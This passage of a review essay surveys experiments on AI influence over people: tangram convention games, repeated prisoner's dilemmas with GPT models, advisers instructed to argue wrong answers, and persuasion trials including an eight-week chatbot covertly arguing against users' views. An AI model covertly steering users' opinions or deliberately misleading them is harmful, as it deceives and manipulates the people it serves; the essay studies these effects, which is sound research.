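*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how a group settles on a description of a tangram, an ambiguous figure made of simple shapes. Each group had 24 members, some of them people and the rest copies of the language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired the members at random, and each wrote one sentence about the figure. Both members of a pair earned more the more similar their sentences were, and each then saw the other's sentence. People knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AI agents were in the group.

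The consensus score in the table is the average similarity of all the sentences in the last round. It would be 1 if they were identical.

| People | Agents | Extra instruction to the agents | Consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 0 | – | 0.695 |
| 21 | 3 | None | 0.751 |
| 16 | 8 | None | 0.534 |
| 12 | 12 | None | 0.594 |
| 6 | 18 | None | 0.725 |
| 16 | 8 | Adopt your partner's phrasing | No significant change from 0.534 |
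| 16 | 8 | Keep to your own phrasing | 0.483 |

With eight agents in the group, the instruction to persist lowered consensus by 9.6 percent (p = 0.001), while the instruction to adopt made no significant difference (p = 0.27). Chen and colleagues also traced the words and ideas in the final descriptions to whoever had used them early on, then divided the agents' contribution to the ideas by their contribution to the words. This ratio was 0.60 without an extra instruction, 0.34 when the agents were told to adopt and 1.30 when they were told to persist. The researchers conclude that persistent agents had more influence on the content. That is plausible, but the ratio would also rise if the agents had only contributed fewer of the words.

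A small quadratic game produces a similar pattern. Put the person's favourite phrasing at 0 and the agent's at 1, and let them choose phrasings $x$ and $y$ with costs

$$(x-y)^2 + x^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (x-y)^2 + k\,(y-1)^2,$$

where $k$ is the agent's attachment to its own phrasing. With $k = 1$, the Nash equilibrium is $x = 1/3$ and $y = 2/3$. With $k = 3$, it is $x = 3/7$ and $y = 6/7$. The stubborn agent draws the person closer to its own phrasing, yet the gap between them grows from 0.33 to 0.43. With $k = 1/3$ the gap shrinks to 0.20, so the game also predicts that adopting agents should improve consensus, which the experiment did not clearly show.

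The experiment tests leadership only loosely. A Stackelberg leader commits for its own benefit, but these agents followed an instruction that reduced the similarity on which their own payoff depended. Partners were also anonymous and changed every round, so people couldn't know which policy they were responding to. Chen and colleagues directly tested whether stubborn agents change a group's convention, but the comparison with how a committed leader would do so is an analogy.

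Agents had an advantage even without the instruction to persist. In the first 20 rounds, people moved towards their partners' phrasing more than the agents did. By the end, people in the groups with eight or more agents had moved further towards the agents' original phrasing than the agents had moved towards the people's. The group with three agents settled on descriptions of a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 listed triangles and squares. People in the group with 18 agents agreed less with the final description, although they had helped to produce it.

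Each condition had only one group, whose members influenced one another for 40 rounds, so the p-values can't rule out that one group started badly by chance. The result also depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the eight agents with a smaller version of Qwen, which varied its descriptions more from round to round, consensus rose from 0.534 to 0.725.

### Conventions that people and models don't share

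Planners that predict a person's best response assume that the person understands the machine's action as intended. That assumption is usually safe when the action is a car crossing a line on the road, but less safe when it is a sentence. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption with pairs who took turns describing one of ten tangrams so that the other could pick it out. Each pair played 50 rounds and saw every figure five times. The first experiment included 109 people. The AI partner was GPT-5, and participants were not told whether their partner was a person.

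| Pair | Correct at the start | Correct at the end | Words per description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, falling to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, falling to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 at the end |

Pairs of people soon settled on short names such as "the ice skater". GPT-5 mostly described how the shapes were arranged. Another copy of GPT-5 learned to interpret these descriptions almost perfectly, but people didn't. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse wording that had worked than wording that hadn't.

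In a follow-up with 142 people, some participants played with a version of GPT-5 that was prompted to use analogies and very short descriptions, and to keep shortening them. Its messages were about as long as those between people, and it reused successful descriptions more often. Participants took it for a person 59 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the ordinary version. Accuracy improved only slightly (p = 0.04) and stayed far below that of pairs of people. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need a shared way of seeing the figures, and that a prompt about style doesn't provide one.

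The researchers had refined the humanlike prompt in games between two copies of GPT-5, where it worked very well. A designer who tested a policy only on simulated users would therefore have expected it to succeed. The driving adviser in the previous section, whose "driver" was a language model, could have the same problem.

Both partners had the same goal in this game, so it involved no influence in the sense of one side gaining by changing the other. But the game shows that knowing a person's goal isn't always enough to predict their response.

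### Repeated games with a chatbot

A *matrix game* avoids the problem of misunderstood descriptions because a table lists the payoffs for each pair of moves. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, most with GPT-5.2 and the rest with each other. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other nothing. Each game had an 80 percent chance of continuing after every round, and everyone played seven games.

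GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in about 90 percent of games or more and then mostly copied its partner's last move, a policy known as *tit-for-tat*. Against this policy, always cooperating earns an average of 150 points per game, while always defecting earns 105, with 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later round. Yet without chat, people cooperated in only 49 percent of rounds, and Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 percent of them always defected.

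A single chat before each game raised cooperation to 84 percent, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85 percent. The chat changed neither the payoffs nor the model's opening move, so it probably worked by changing what people expected. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of this repeated game, and someone who expects mutual defection does best to defect. Predicting what people will do therefore requires knowing their beliefs about the partner as well as the partner's policy.

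Experience also made people more responsive. Without chat, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34 percent in the first three games to 52 percent in the last three. People gained by going along with the model's policy, so there was no reason for its influence to fade, whereas in driving they learned to resist a car that gained at their expense.

People who could chat before every round also seemed to play differently with a human partner than with an AI. About 40 percent played tit-for-tat with another person, but none did with the AI. Another strategy, cooperating unconditionally, was used by 40 percent of people with the AI and 15 percent with a person. These estimates are rough because the two strategies look identical as long as the partner cooperates, and the games between people took place at a different university. Participants nearly always kept their promises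 to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time, whereas a program can do both every time.

Earlier models behaved differently. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play each other and simple scripted strategies. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once, and it failed to take turns in a game where each player preferred a different meeting place. It became more forgiving if the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, and coordinated better if it first had to predict the other player's move. No people took part in these tests. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later experiments with human partners found that asking the model for a prediction first also made people more likely to believe they were playing with a person.

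It is less clear whether people or models adapt faster. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) had people and models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against opponents that changed strategy partway through. They describe the models as slower than people in the introduction, but as equal or better in the abstract. Their measurements support the abstract, since the best model needed 3.7 rounds to recover and people needed 5.4.

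But only ten people took part, and other numbers are inconsistent. The text describes people as more cooperative than the model after the switch, but in the results table they cooperate 62 percent of the time and the model 67 percent. The payoffs also look wrong, because under the stated rules a player who cooperates 78.5 percent of the time can average at most 3.43 points per round, and the table gives 4.12. The model may well have been faster in this test, but it would be unwise to base a model of human behavior on these figures.

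### Advice that keeps being wrong

People seem to learn to ignore a bad adviser only if they find out that the advice was bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. The fifth conversation measured how much people still relied on the adviser.

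In the third experiment, with 420 participants, the adviser ended by arguing against the correct answer that each person had felt surest about. About half the participants had conversations with GPT-4.5, and the others saw a one-line hint. The table shows how often the conversations changed people's minds.

| After each conversation, people | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
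| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw the correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Didn't see it | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row isn't significant. In an earlier experiment without feedback, which ended with a question people felt unsure about, the figures were 90 percent for the adviser that had always been right and 89 percent for the one that had always been wrong.

A model of beliefs can explain this. Suppose someone initially trusts the adviser as much as if it had been right in 8 of 10 earlier cases. After four known mistakes, their confidence falls to 8 out of 14, or 57 percent. If they never learn of the mistakes, it stays at 80 percent. A driver who tries to pass a car finds out within seconds whether it gives way, but someone who takes bad career advice may never learn that it was bad. So the fading influence found in driving may not carry over to much of what people ask chatbots.

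Even with feedback, people had trouble working out why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, the consistently wrong adviser had been instructed to argue for wrong answers, but the people it advised rated it about equally likely to be mistaken and to be misleading them on purpose. The games with hidden goals assume that people infer a machine's goal from its actions, but five conversations were not enough for these people to do so.

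In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 won people over in 83 percent of all conversations, and human advisers did so in 65 percent. GPT-5 was more persuasive at the end after a perfect record (90 percent) than after a mixed one (55 percent), but the record made no significant difference for human advisers. A model of the human partner fitted to how people treat one another would not have captured this difference.

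### One conversation or eight weeks

The largest persuasion trials measure the effect of a single conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, using models that included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a 100-point scale, AI moved people's political opinions about 13 points further towards the side it argued for than a neutral chat did. Elite debaters, who had prepared and could earn bonuses, moved them 8.3 points.

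The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The accuracy of a partner's claims mattered surprisingly little. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (r = 0.05). In the advice experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were better at resisting falsehoods on questions they felt sure about. In the first conversation of the second experiment, before the adviser had a track record, it persuaded people 88 percent of the time with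 true answers and 54 percent of the time with false ones.

Most of the change in opinion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. But *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which the effect had not shrunk after 14 days.

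This fading differs from that in the driving experiments, where people kept meeting the same car. Most people in the persuasion trials had no further contact with the persuader on that topic, so a later drop in the effect is weak evidence of whether they would have resisted the persuader the next time.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) come closer to studying repeated encounters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

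Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the survey had been a vote, these shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points.

One reason is that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Frequency doesn't explain everything, because the third of users with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions didn't move more. A passing remark is probably also much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

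The comparison also somewhat favours the open conversation, because users took the survey right after it but might have seen a hidden argument weeks earlier. Among users who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.099, still less than a third of the effect of the open conversation. This group is also self-selected, because membership depended on what users chose to talk about.

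The weekly surveys showed no clear build-up of influence. They also showed no clear loss, because there was little influence to begin with. Users became slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). A company planning for long-term influence would have to weigh the benefit of stronger arguments against the risk of losing users.

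### Effects that a physical game leaves out

In a game with fixed cost functions and a purely physical state, a machine can change what a person does only by changing the physical situation or its own policy. Such a game can't represent a changed opinion about basic income or trust in an adviser. A planner could add trust to the state as a belief about how often the adviser is right. An opinion is harder to place in the model, because a rating on a scale can't show whether someone who comes to support basic income has changed their beliefs or their values.

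Donations raise a similar problem. In the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Giving a penny cost the donor a penny in every condition, so a cost function that counted only money would predict no gifts. Claude had instructions to explain what donations achieve, so a game in which people care about others and learn how much good a gift does could account for the result. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

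*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) suggests that designers can't use changes in opinion to predict changes in behaviour. Conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that changed actions most. Prompts that told the model to give information about the issue were relatively effective at changing opinions but had no such advantage in changing actions.

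Longer use may also change what people tell a machine. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice daily for five days. Those whose model drew on earlier conversations or an intake survey differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. In the earlier games with hidden information, what a machine can observe depends on its sensors and the players' positions. But a chatbot's user decides how much to reveal, and the chatbot's behaviour may affect that decision.
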